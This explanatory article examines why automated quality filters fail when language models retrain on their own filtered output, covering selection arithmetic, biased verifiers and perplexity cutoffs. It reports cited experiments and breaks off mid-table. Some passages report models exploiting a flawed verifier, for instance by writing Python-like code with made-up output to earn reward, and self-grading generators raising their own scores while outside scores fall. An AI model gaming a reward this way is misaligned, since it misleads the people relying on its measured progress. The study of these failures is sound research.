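# Why automated quality filters fail on drifting self-generated training data

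## Why does a filter that works in the first round fail in later ones?

Suppose a language model (the generator) writes a large batch of answers, an automatic filter removes the worst of them, and the model's next version trains on the rest. In the first round, almost any reasonable filter makes the training set cleaner than the raw output, and checking a sample by hand will confirm this. But some errors get past the filter, and the next version of the generator learns to produce them. The same filter is then likely to miss them again.

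### The selection arithmetic

Sort the generator's outputs into good and flawed. Let the filter accept a good output with probability g and a flawed one with probability f. If flawed outputs make up a share s of everything the generator writes, their share of the accepted set is

s' = s·f / (s·f + (1 − s)·g)

This is just Bayes' theorem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, uses the same step to show that a weaker generator runs a higher risk of false accepts, meaning bad outputs that the filter lets through. Now assume that the next generator reproduces the accepted set exactly. Then s' is the flaw's new share of the output, and the formula becomes very simple in terms of odds, s/(1 − s):

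new odds = old odds × f/g

The odds after t rounds are the starting odds times (f/g)^t, so they grow if f/g is above one and shrink if it is below one.

A flaw might appear in 1% of outputs, such as a smooth, confident style that hides a missing step. If the filter gives smooth writing higher scores, and so accepts 95% of flawed outputs but only 60% of good ones, the odds of an output being flawed multiply by 1.58 each round.

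| Rounds of retraining | Flawed share of outputs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 61% |
| 5 | 9% | 63% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% |
| 15 | 91% | 92% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% |

An inspector who read a hundred accepted outputs after the first round would expect to find one or two flawed ones, and would probably not worry. By round ten, half of the outputs are flawed. Meanwhile, the pass rate, the share of outputs that the filter accepts, has risen from 60% to 78%, as it also would if the generator were improving.

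Whatever the starting numbers, the pass rate can never fall if the filter is frozen (kept unchanged while the generator trains) and each model exactly reproduces the distribution of accepted outputs, even when quality declines. Each round increases the pass rate by the variance of the acceptance probability across outputs divided by the current pass rate, and a variance is never negative.

Most filters do catch most errors, so a fairer example has two kinds of flaw. Suppose 20% of the starting outputs contain an obvious error, which the filter accepts only one time in ten, and another 1% contain the flaw it favours. The total share of flawed outputs drops from 21% to 6% after one round and to under 4% after two. It then rises to 5% at round three, 11% at round five and 24% at round seven, which is worse than at the start. Someone who extrapolated from the first two rounds would conclude that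 the loop works.

A flaw can gain on good outputs only if the filter rejects some good outputs. A verifier (a filter that checks correctness) that accepts every right answer has g = 1, so no wrong answer can become more common relative to right ones. Wrong answers that the verifier misses can still do lasting damage. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, makes an error the verifier misses 5% of the time, and makes errors the verifier catches the other 75%. After one round, it is right 80% of the time and makes the missed error 20% of the time. These shares then stay the same because the verifier accepts both kinds of answer at equal rates.

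At the other extreme, if f is zero, the flaw vanishes in one round no matter how many good outputs the filter rejects. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) found this asymmetry in models that train on their own code. With training sets of equal size, removing three quarters of the correct programs changed the success rate on new problems by 0.03 points, which was not statistically significant. Training with 25% false positives lowered it by 1.58 points.

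### What exact reproduction leaves out

Real training does not copy the accepted set in proportion. It generalises, and generalisation can work against a flaw or for it.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a simulation of a filter with a blind spot, a kind of bad output that the filter regularly accepts. A small classifier trained for eight rounds with a verifier that approved everything inside one fixed region of the input space. The classifier's accepted answers went back into training as if they were correct, and a teacher supplied true labels for the rejected ones. The error rate fell from 43.8% to 35.6%, although Rajput and colleagues had expected that the recycled errors might raise it. It fell because what the classifier learned outside the blind spot carried over into it. Leaving the accepted answers out of training gave an even lower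 error rate, 30.4%, so recycling did some harm, but a calculation that ignored the carryover would have overstated it. The teacher's true labels also make this setting more favorable than one where the filter is the only source of correction.

If each new generator exactly reproduces the filtered data, a filter that only accepts or rejects outputs has its full effect in the first round. The new generator writes only outputs the filter accepts, so further filtering changes nothing. Actual models don't reproduce the data exactly, but their gains also shrink in later rounds. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on its own verified solutions. The second round's gain was about a quarter of the first's on easier problems (1.9 against 7.2) and about half on harder ones (2.8 against 5.1).

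Developers also rarely train on filtered outputs alone. Suppose that half of each round's data comes from the original source, where 1% of examples have the flaw. In the running example, the flaw then levels off at about 2.3%. It stays rare as long as filtered outputs make up less than g/f of the mix, which is 63% here. If they make up 80%, the flaw levels off near 47%. How well outside data stabilises the loop therefore depends on how strongly the filter favours the flaw, which nobody running the loop has measured.

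### Curation removes good outputs too

The same multiplication applies to any score, even one that doesn't divide samples into good and flawed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model the choices of people who use image generators, who typically see four candidate pictures and keep one. In the model, a person picks one of K candidates, each with probability proportional to e^r, where the reward r measures how much people like that candidate. The next generator trains on the picks.

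As K grows large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r and rescales. The odds between two outputs whose rewards differ by d shift by a factor of e^d per round; the 1.58 in the earlier example corresponds to a reward gap of 0.46. After t rounds, the starting probabilities have been multiplied by e^(tr) and rescaled. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of tuning a model to preference scores, has the same solution when the penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight 1/t. Ten rounds of curation therefore amount to preference tuning with a tenth of the penalty weight that corresponds to one round. Repeated best-of-n selection, which keeps whichever of n outputs a reward model (a model trained to predict such preferences) scores highest, pushes the generator in the same direction.

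Ferbach and colleagues proved that, over repeated rounds of filtering, the generator converges to its own starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. The average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises every round by at least a fixed multiple of the variance of e^r, and that variance goes to zero. All other outputs disappear, including good ones that score slightly lower. This would happen even with a filter that never prefers a bad output to a good one, if it ranked some good outputs above others.

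Their image experiments show the effect at modest scale. In each of ten rounds, a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, produced 50,000 images, and a selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes, as the theorem predicts. More worryingly, the class proportions also grew more and more uneven when the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whatever the class, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

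Mixing in two real images for every curated one kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the generator can then move from the reference data, but it holds only if reference data makes up more than half of the mix when the choice is between two candidates, and more than three quarters when it is among four. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) adds that a limited amount of real data does not protect against malicious curation.

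### Three routes to failure

In the cases so far, the filter would accept or reject any given output the same way in every round, and only the mixture of outputs changes. The filter has a fixed blind spot, and later rounds produce more of the outputs that exploit it. In principle, a very careful test could find this weakness before the first round, because the flaw already exists but rarely shows.

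In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such weaknesses into a verifier. They used reinforcement learning to train two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with the verifier's yes or no as the reward at every step. When the verifier made moderate numbers of random mistakes, training only slowed. When it made a systematic error, also accepting any answer within a certain margin of the correct one, its false accept rate rose to nearly one by about step 50. After that, almost every attempt earned the reward and improvement stalled.

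When the verifier approved anything containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off below what clean training reached. When the word was "python", performance fell to almost nothing, as the models began writing Python-like code and making up its output. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these results well. Halving the margin, so that the verifier accepted errors in only one direction, lowered the initial rate of false accepts but made the result worse.

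Phrases that were rare at the start and went with wrong answers tended to die out before training could amplify them, so rarity gave some protection. This is consistent with the arithmetic when correct outputs pass the filter as easily as flawed ones, but it means the first table is not a reliable forecast for every rare flaw.

Retraining can also make a filter outdated by changing the generator's output distribution, a change called drift. After enough drift, the filter must judge text unlike anything it was built or tested on. The acceptance rates f and g then change, and the filter makes errors that no first-round test could have found, because no text of that kind existed yet.

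Rajput and colleagues offer evidence for staleness, though it is indirect because they compared separate models rather than one model changing over time. They used one verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to check solutions to school mathematics problems from models of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. The larger models' mistakes were more convincing. Larger models also make fewer mistakes, so the total number of false accepts need not rise. Still, a developer who calibrated the verifier on the small model and used the same figure for the large one would have underestimated the rate of false accepts by a factor of more than four.

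Finally, training the generator can change the filter itself, either because the two share parameters or because the filter retrains on labels the generator supplied. Human judgement can shift similarly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes change along with what the generator shows them. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studies image generators that grade their own work, and separates this cause of failure from the others by comparing a frozen judge with one that shares the generator's parameters. With both judges, self-assigned scores rose while outside scores fell.

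In practice the routes overlap, and none of them shows up in the loop's own measurements. Rajput and colleagues ran a loop in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's corrections of its rejected answers. As judged by the verifier, the error in the system's delivered output stayed near 3% throughout, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. The result shows that a filter can greatly underestimate error, but it is little evidence of which route does the most harm, because this was a single training run and the damage came from the corrections themselves rather than from recycled false accepts.

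### Retraining converges to the verifier's centre

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of a training loop with an imperfect filter. It studies model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity in a model trained repeatedly on model-generated data, using linear regression as the test case. Each data point is a pair (x, y), where y equals x·θ plus random noise and θ is the true vector of coefficients. The generator is an estimate of θ, initially fitted to a limited set of real data. In each round, the generator produces synthetic pairs, a verifier accepts some of them, and θ is re-estimated from the accepted pairs alone.

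The verifier has rough knowledge of the answer: it places θ somewhere in a ball with centre c and radius r. It accepts a pair when

|y − x·c| ≤ r‖x‖ + τ

where τ is an allowance for noise. In words, it passes anything close enough to what its own best guess would predict. The distance between c and θ is the verifier's bias. The radius r governs its selectivity, and a smaller r means a stricter filter. The loop receives only the yes or no, never c or r.

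What does one round do to the expected squared error? Yi and colleagues split it into three parts:

- Synthetic variance, the noise from having only finitely many synthetic samples. It shrinks as the number of accepted samples grows, so a developer can buy it down.
- Verification variance, which is what remains of the randomness in the original real data. Filtering reduces it, because pairs that reflect an unlucky initial estimate tend to fall outside the accepted band.
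- Verification bias, the systematic pull towards c where c differs from θ. More synthetic data does nothing about it.

Filtering helps in a given round when it removes more variance than it adds bias. A generator that starts from little data has high variance, so even a mediocre verifier can improve it at first. The improvement comes from the verifier's information about θ, which the loop transfers to the generator one bit per sample.

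Over many rounds, the variance in the estimate runs out, but the filter keeps pulling the estimate toward c, the center of the range the verifier accepts. In one dimension, the generator produces a bell curve of values around its current estimate, and the verifier discards those outside an interval around c. If the estimate is to the left of c, the verifier removes more of the left tail than the right, which moves the average of the remaining values slightly to the right. Retraining produces a full bell curve around this new average, and the verifier filters the values again.

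Yi and colleagues prove that each such step shrinks the distance to c by at least a constant factor ρ below one. As the number of accepted samples grows, the noise also dies away, and the estimate converges to c, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center". The verifier's strictness affects how fast the estimate converges but not the point it converges to. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate toward c, and it wanders.

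A noiseless example shows how a filter can work early and fail later. Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 0.3, the first estimate is −0.5, and the estimate's distance from the centre is multiplied by 0.7 each round.

| Round | Estimate | Distance to centre | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
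| 4 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Over the first three rounds, the loop cuts the error from 0.50 to 0.03. By then the estimate has passed the truth, and as it continues towards the centre, the error grows back towards 0.3. Every round still counts as an improvement by the verifier's standard. Knowing to stop at round three would require a measurement of the truth, and anyone who had one would have little need for the verifier. The pattern depends on the starting point. From 1.0, the error would fall towards 0.3 and stay there, while from 0.2 it would grow from the first round.

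Even a lenient filter can cause this. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a verifier that accepts everything within 1.8 of its centre pulls the generator toward that centre at roughly the rate in the table. Once the generator's outputs are centred there, the verifier rejects only about 7% of them.

In the paper's appendix, Yi and colleagues consider a verifier that sets an upper limit but no lower one. The estimate then has no centre to converge to, and they prove that it falls without limit. With a ceiling at 0, a start at 0 and no sampling noise, the first three rounds take the estimate to −0.80, −1.17 and −1.40, while the pass rate rises from 50% to 79%, 88% and 92%. The filter shifts the estimate less as it gets further from the ceiling, but the shift never reaches zero. Many practical quality filters are also one-sided, keeping whatever scores above some threshold and checking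 nothing else.

### How well the experiments bear this out

The regression simulations match the theory closely, which is expected because they satisfy nearly all of its assumptions. With eight coefficients, 100 real samples and 800 synthetic ones, one round of filtered retraining gave a better estimate than the original when the verifier's bias was small and a worse one when it was large. The change occurred at about the level of bias the formula predicted. Over 60 rounds, as the sample grew from 100 to 5,500, a biased verifier drew the estimate away from the truth and to the verifier's own centre, and did so faster when it was stricter. An unbiased verifier kept improving the estimate. The results followed the same pattern with random inputs and with acceptance regions of other shapes.

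For images, Yi and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their generator began with only 500 real images. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and in each round they kept the 10% of samples per digit that it rated most likely to be real. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones (lower is better). After 40 rounds, the best filtered model reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality collapsed. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued earlier or declined.

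That is a strong result for filtering, but the verifier in the best run was trained on 60,000 real images and the generator on 500. When the generator also started from all 60,000, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement.

The predicted reversal appeared on a second measure, a loss based on the probability the model assigns to real test images. This loss improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending near 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on everything. Meanwhile, FID kept improving. The verifier selected for realistic appearance, so the loop improved appearance. Adding 50,000 synthetic images per round instead of 5,000 sped up the early gains but barely changed the end point.

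The language experiment is the weakest of the three as a test of filter failure because its filter relied on human-written answers, which few developers who train on generated text have. SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, first learned to summarise news articles from 12.5% of the XSUM dataset. In each of 15 rounds, it summarised the training articles, and an oracle filter selected the 12.5% of its summaries with the most word overlap with the human-written references for retraining. Scores rose early and then levelled off, while an unfiltered run hovered around its starting point.

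The linear model has limits that matter for text, some of which Yi and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes a single true parameter, which open-ended language may not have, and it combines accuracy and diversity into one distance. Its generator also regains its full spread of noise every round, so it cannot lose diversity in the way that Ferbach and colleagues describe. The model's filter accepts a band around one centre that lies near the truth. A language filter's accepted region is surely more irregular, with patches of nonsense far from anything good, and the generator might end up in whichever patch is easiest to reach.

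### When an imperfect filter is good enough

None of this makes imperfect filtering useless, and two lines of work set out conditions under which it suffices.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) considers a single round in which a classifier learns from machine-made labels that a filter has pruned. In the limit of unlimited data, the new model is perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below 1/(1 + f/g) and always wrong if it is above. Here f/g is the same ratio as in the selection arithmetic, and the threshold is the point at which wrong labels become the majority of the accepted set. The threshold is one half with no filter and rises to one with a perfect filter, in which case the generator only has to be right some of the time.

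For the running example, with f = 0.95 and g = 0.60, this formula gives a threshold of 39%, far above the 1% of outputs that have the flaw. By this result the flaw should vanish in one round, whereas by the selection arithmetic it takes over. Both calculations are correct, but they assume different things about what the student does with a minority of errors. Feng and colleagues' classifier learns the majority rule and averages the exceptions away, while a generator that reproduces its training set keeps them all. Errors scattered at random behave more like those in the classifier's data. But a language model can learn a consistent habit, such as a turn of phrase or a stock wrong step, from a small fraction of its data, so those are the errors that ought to worry people who run these loops.

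Feng and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic half of their theory. They trained a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, and it got 20.2% of cases right to within 1%. Its 50 top candidates for each matrix included a correct one 60.4% of the time. But picking the candidate with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one most predictable under the model, gave a correct answer only 19.2% of the time, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to which candidates were correct.

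With a perfect outside verifier, the retrained model's accuracy nearly doubled. A verifier didn't have to be very accurate to break even. The break-even threshold was about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting every correct answer and roughly half of the wrong ones.

On news summaries by Llama 2, selection by the stronger Llama 3 did no better than random choice, so a stronger model is not automatically a better filter. Llama 2's selection of its own most predictable summaries did beat the original generator, but Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra articles that came with the selected summaries. All of these results stop after one round, where the selection arithmetic also shows few problems.

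*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence over many rounds, but under the stronger assumption that the quality check is exact. In each round the model tries every prompt several times, the check keeps the correct responses, and the prompts with no correct response go to an outside labeller. The labeller needs to get only some fixed fraction β of these prompts right, and it doesn't need to know which ones. The number of rounds needed to reach a final error rate of ε then grows like log(1/ε)/β. If the labeller is right one time in ten, a suitable weighting of its answers brings the error below 5% within 58 rounds.

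A labeller this weak is enough because the check is exact, which means f is zero and the check never accepts a wrong answer. The labeller provides a first correct answer on prompts where the model has none, which filtering alone cannot do.

Amin and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its score on test problems fell from 21.9% to 15.3% after five rounds of retraining on unfiltered output. When they kept only solutions with the correct final answer, the score rose to 37.1% instead, about the same as training on human-written solutions (36.9%). Adding the weak labeller raised it to 44.6%. On a small set of programming problems, the labeller's advantage on test problems mostly disappeared.

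The labeller in these runs was itself a copy of Gemma 2 2B. It was given extra attempts at the hard problems, and an answer key separated the correct attempts from the incorrect ones, so the outside information came from the key. Amin and colleagues leave the study of filters that make mistakes for future work.

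## Why does low perplexity not show that text is good?

Most of what a language model writes can't be checked against a known answer, as arithmetic can, so many developers filter ordinary prose by perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a scoring model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words). It takes little compute and needs no human labels. Low perplexity means only that the scoring model predicted the text well, but developers often take it as a sign of fluency, and sometimes of quality in general.

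### The formula, and how a loop beats it

Suppose a text has m tokens, and the scoring model gives the i-th token a probability p_i after reading the tokens before it. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σ ln p_i )

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model assigns every token a probability of 1.

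Perplexity depends on the average surprise per token, so adding easily predicted tokens lowers it even if they make the text worse. The simplest way to add such tokens is repetition. A 20-token sentence with perplexity 20 has a total surprise of 20 × ln 20, or 59.9. Suppose a generator repeats the sentence nine more times. The scoring model has the earlier copies in its context, so it gives each repeated token a probability of, say, 0.9. Each repeated token then adds only 0.105 to the total, and all 180 add 19.0. The average over 200 tokens is 78.9/200 = 0.394, which gives a perplexity of about 1.5.

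| Copies of the sentence | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.5 |

A filter that discards everything above 10 would reject this sentence if it appeared once and accept it if it appeared twice.

The 0.9 probability is realistic. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, fed repeated Wikipedia sentences to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. From the first repetition onward, the median token of the repeated sentence had a probability above 0.9 in every model. But it took 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model, for every token to exceed 0.9 in half of the sentences, so the first few copies would lower perplexity somewhat less than the table shows.

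Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured the effect by damaging good text. They took 2,786 passages from well-rated Wikipedia articles, repeated the last ten tokens of each twelve times, and scored the results with GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model. The average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. A few extreme passages inflate the starting average, but perplexity did not rise for any passage.

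Length and punctuation also affected perplexity. GPT-2 Large gave two sentences about the emperor Nero perplexities of 77 and 188 separately, but only 61 when they were joined. In a related test, removing only the final punctuation mark from each passage raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. A single cutoff for all texts therefore favours long ones, and a missing full stop can decide whether a short one passes.

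### Good text sits in the middle

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue passages from the web, then scored the continuations with the same model. Human continuations had a perplexity of 12.4. When the model always chose the most probable next token, its continuations had a perplexity of 1.5, but 74% of them ended in a loop. When it sampled from its full distribution, including unlikely tokens, loops were as rare as in human text, but perplexity was 22.7 and the text was often incoherent.

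For the vast majority of phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tested, each repetition made the next one more probable. They suggest that human writing has middling perplexity because people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep using words that are harder to predict. If this conjecture is right, a better scoring model would not make low perplexity a sign of good text.

Newer models still loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how models that write out long chains of reasoning become more confident in continuing a repetition the longer it goes on. One model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its answers to competition maths problems when it always chose the most probable token, while the larger model that had supplied its training text looped in 4%. Sampling more randomly removed most of the loops, so how common they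 are during self-training depends a good deal on how the developer samples.

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) looked for memorised passages in the output of Pythia-6.9B, an open model. They also found that looping and incoherent stretches had surprisingly low perplexity, and left these out of their main analysis. The six-token fragments with the highest perplexity were mostly pieces of sensible technical sentences. Fragments that short are hard to score by any method, but the result is a reason not to treat high perplexity as proof of nonsense.

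An appendix to *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the perplexities of a handful of generated texts under a more recent scorer, OLMo2-13B. A text made of repetitions and one written in very simple language had the lowest perplexities. A well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest.

Some work on training data treats low perplexity as a sign of quality. *OPERA* (2026) builds training examples in which a model revises its own reasoning. At each point of revision, the model writes several candidate steps, and the method keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, on the grounds that the most probable step is the most logically consistent. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compares reasoning data from three models and takes the lowest average perplexity, 2.5 against 2.9 and 3.0, as a sign of better overall quality.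 That data may well be better, but simpler wording or more repeated phrasing could produce the same gap.

### One cutoff or two

A one-sided filter discards only texts with high perplexity, so text stuck in a loop passes whenever the scoring model can predict the repetition. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) applies such a filter to model-written responses, and *BhashaKritika* (2025) applies one to synthetic text in Indian languages. *BhashaKritika* sets the cutoff for each language at the 80th percentile of clean, high-quality samples, so one in five of those samples scores above it. It then raises the cutoff by hand for languages where the filter rejects too much good text.

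A two-sided filter keeps the middle of the perplexity range. *SynthCoder* (2025) discards the 5% of code-completion examples with the lowest perplexity because the model has probably already mastered them, and the 5% with the highest because they contain more errors. Keeping the lowest-perplexity text and keeping the middle range are both rules that come from filtering web pages. For instance, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) tried three filters on web text, which kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the half with the lowest perplexity, and the middle half.

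Perplexity filtering has worked well on web pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most effective known way to remove noise from web text, though the paper proposes a method that needs less compute and did slightly better in its tests. The version it describes uses a small reference model and discards the documents whose perplexity is furthest from the median in either direction. Self-generated text is harder to filter than web pages because the model that writes it has been trained on what the filter previously kept, whereas whoever wrote the junk on web pages has not.

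In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) show what text is like beyond each end of the band. They trained copies of GPT-2 to generate text for a second model to learn from. One reward was for low perplexity, and another was for the second model's loss on the newest batch, which favors text that is hard to predict. They then used the original GPT-2 to score samples from each generator.

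| Source of text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Generator rewarded for low perplexity | 5.8 | 47% |
| Real web text | 25.4 | 3% |
| Original GPT-2 | 63.1 | 2% |
| Generator rewarded for the second model's loss | 169.7 | 0.2% |

A filter that rejects only high-perplexity text would remove the near-noise in the last row but keep the repetition in the first. A band from 10 to 100 would exclude both, at least on average. But ordinary samples from GPT-2 had more than twice the perplexity of real text, so a narrow band around the perplexity of real text would discard most of what the generator wrote.

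The repetitive text was also the worst training data by one measure. After training on it, the second model's perplexity on real web text rose from 24.7 to 32.9, compared with 29.0 after training on the near-noise and 26.6 after training on ordinary GPT-2 samples. But when Su and colleagues fine-tuned the models on seven language-understanding tasks, all of those trained on synthetic text beat the original, including the one trained on repetition (75.9 against 73.9), and the differences among them were small. Bad prose can apparently still be of some use as training data, although the largest rise in perplexity came from the text that a low-perplexity rule prefers.

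A lower cutoff catches loops only if the scoring model gives them unusually low perplexity. BhashaKritika and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* both used a 5-gram model, an older kind that needs much less compute and predicts each token from the previous four. With so little context, ten copies of an ordinary sentence get about the same score as one copy, so they fall inside the accepted band. BhashaKritika's pipeline has a separate check for repetitive text.

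### Why fluent errors pass both rules

Loops and noise affect tokens throughout a passage, so they shift the average surprise, but a factual error usually changes only a few tokens. For example, a 200-token passage might have a perplexity of 12 and contain a correct year to which the scoring model gives a probability of 50%. Replacing it with a wrong year at 1% raises the total surprise by ln 50, or 3.9. Spread over 200 tokens, that raises the perplexity from 12.0 to 12.2. Perplexity normally varies far more than that between good passages, so no cutoff could separate the two versions.

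Even this small penalty appears only if the scoring model gives the right year a higher probability than the wrong one. If it has learned the same mistake as the generator, the wrong year is more probable, and the error lowers the perplexity. This is likely when the generator scores its own work, because it tends to write text to which it assigns high probability. Later sentences that build on the error are also easy to predict, since they are consistent with it.

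In the selection arithmetic, such errors pass about as often as good text, so f/g is close to one and the filter leaves their share unchanged. If correct text contains more rare names and exact figures than vague or invented text does, a one-sided filter passes errors more often than good text, and f/g rises above one. The same limit appeared in Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment. It also applies to images: the generators in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* got worse while their outputs stayed within the starting model's normal likelihood range.

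### Which model does the scoring?

Perplexity depends on the model used to score the text, and in a self-training loop a developer has three main options for that model. One is a fixed reference, which stays the same in every round, such as a small model trained on Wikipedia or a frozen copy of the starting generator. It gives a text the same score in round ten as in round one, so developers can compare rounds. But if they keep selecting for low perplexity, the generator moves toward text that is most predictable under the reference, much as the estimate in Yi and colleagues' regression moved to the verifier's centre.

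The current generator is a convenient model for scoring perplexity because it is already loaded and trained on the relevant subject matter. The score is then self-perplexity, the perplexity of a text under the model that generated it. When a model samples freely from its own distribution, the average negative log-probability of its samples is the entropy of that distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible outputs. Self-perplexity therefore falls whenever the output narrows, whether or not the narrowing improves the text.

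Selection by self-perplexity also speeds up the narrowing, regardless of which outputs are better. Suppose each round keeps outputs in proportion to the probability the scoring model gives them, and the next generator reproduces what is left. Suppose also that one of two equally long outputs starts out twice as probable as the other. If the frozen starting model is the scorer, the odds between them double every round and reach 16 to 1 after three rounds. If the current generator is the scorer, the odds square every round and reach 256 to 1 in the same time.

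An unrelated model, from another developer or trained on other data, is less likely to share the generator's mistakes, but it still gives repetitive text low perplexity. Chen and Wang's eleven models came from several families, and all of them gave high probabilities to repeated sentences that none of them had written. An unrelated model may also give a good text high perplexity because its training data covered little of the subject.

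| Scoring model | Discard only high perplexity | Keep a middle band |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Misses loops, bland text and fluent errors; rejects good text unlike its training data | Catches loops if it can notice repetition; misses fluent errors; may reject a generator that has changed for the better |
| Current generator | Misses loops and its own habitual errors; a fixed cutoff gets looser as self-perplexity falls | Catches extreme loops; misses its own habitual errors; a band set by percentile moves along with the drift |
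| Unrelated model | Misses loops and any errors it also finds plausible; rejects subjects it does not know | Catches loops and noise; misses errors that both models find plausible |

The choice between a fixed and a percentile cutoff matters most when the generator scores its own text. As the perplexity it assigns to that text falls, a fixed upper limit rejects less and less. A percentile cutoff, recomputed each round, always rejects the same share, so the pass rate stays constant even as the text changes. A fixed lower limit would at least begin to reject a lot of text once the output became too predictable.

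### Falling self-perplexity in practice

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) tracked how the language of five small models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, changed as they trained on their own output. Each model went through eleven generations, counting the original. In each generation, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on all of them, with no human text mixed in. The self-perplexity of GPT-2, the smallest model, first rose from 41.2 to 44.5, then fell in every generation to 13.1.

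By common measures, GPT-2's writing became more sophisticated over the same period. The average word grew from 4.9 to 6.2 letters, the vocabulary became more varied, and the grammatical trees of its sentences grew deeper. Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. But question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and parentheses by 57%. One fluent, formal sentence from the last generation, about "how quickly humans can adapt rapidly enough so it can become more dangerous", means almost nothing.

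When Liu repeated the procedure on GPT-2 with fresh human text instead of the model's own, none of the features changed much, so continued training alone does not explain the losses. The details vary between models. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks rose by 44%, although passives fell by half there too. All the prompts were openings of declarative sentences, which discourage questions, and the passive detector found only about a third of the passives in a hand-checked sample. The general pattern, in which surface markers become more common and more complex constructions become rarer, is better supported than any single percentage.

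This experiment used no filter, so we can only infer what one would have accepted. If the current generator had scored the text, a maximum perplexity of 41, the starting average, would probably have let through most of the text by the last generation. A minimum of 20 would have begun to reject typical output at the sixth round of retraining, when the average reached 18.8. But Liu reports only averages, not scores for individual texts, and each average comes from the model that wrote the text. The original GPT-2, kept frozen, might have assigned the later text higher perplexity instead of lower. A filter would also have changed what each generation learned from, which might have changed the outcome.

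### A direct test of perplexity tiers

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, did use a filter, and they tested larger models. These were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training data is public. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and continued its training on them. Without a filter, average scores on six benchmarks fell over three rounds from 59.9 to 58.6 for the 7B model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the 13B model. When GPT-4o compared samples of the 7B model's unprompted text with real training text, it preferred the real text 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

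For the filter test, the 7B model wrote three times as much text as it needed. Nakamura and colleagues divided the text into low, middle and high tiers by its perplexity under the current model, then trained a separate copy of the model on each tier.

| Text used for one round of training | Average benchmark score | Perplexity on original training data |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 11.04 |
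| Unfiltered | 59.5 | 11.34 |
| Low tier | 59.8 | 11.43 |
| Middle tier | 59.9 | 11.37 |
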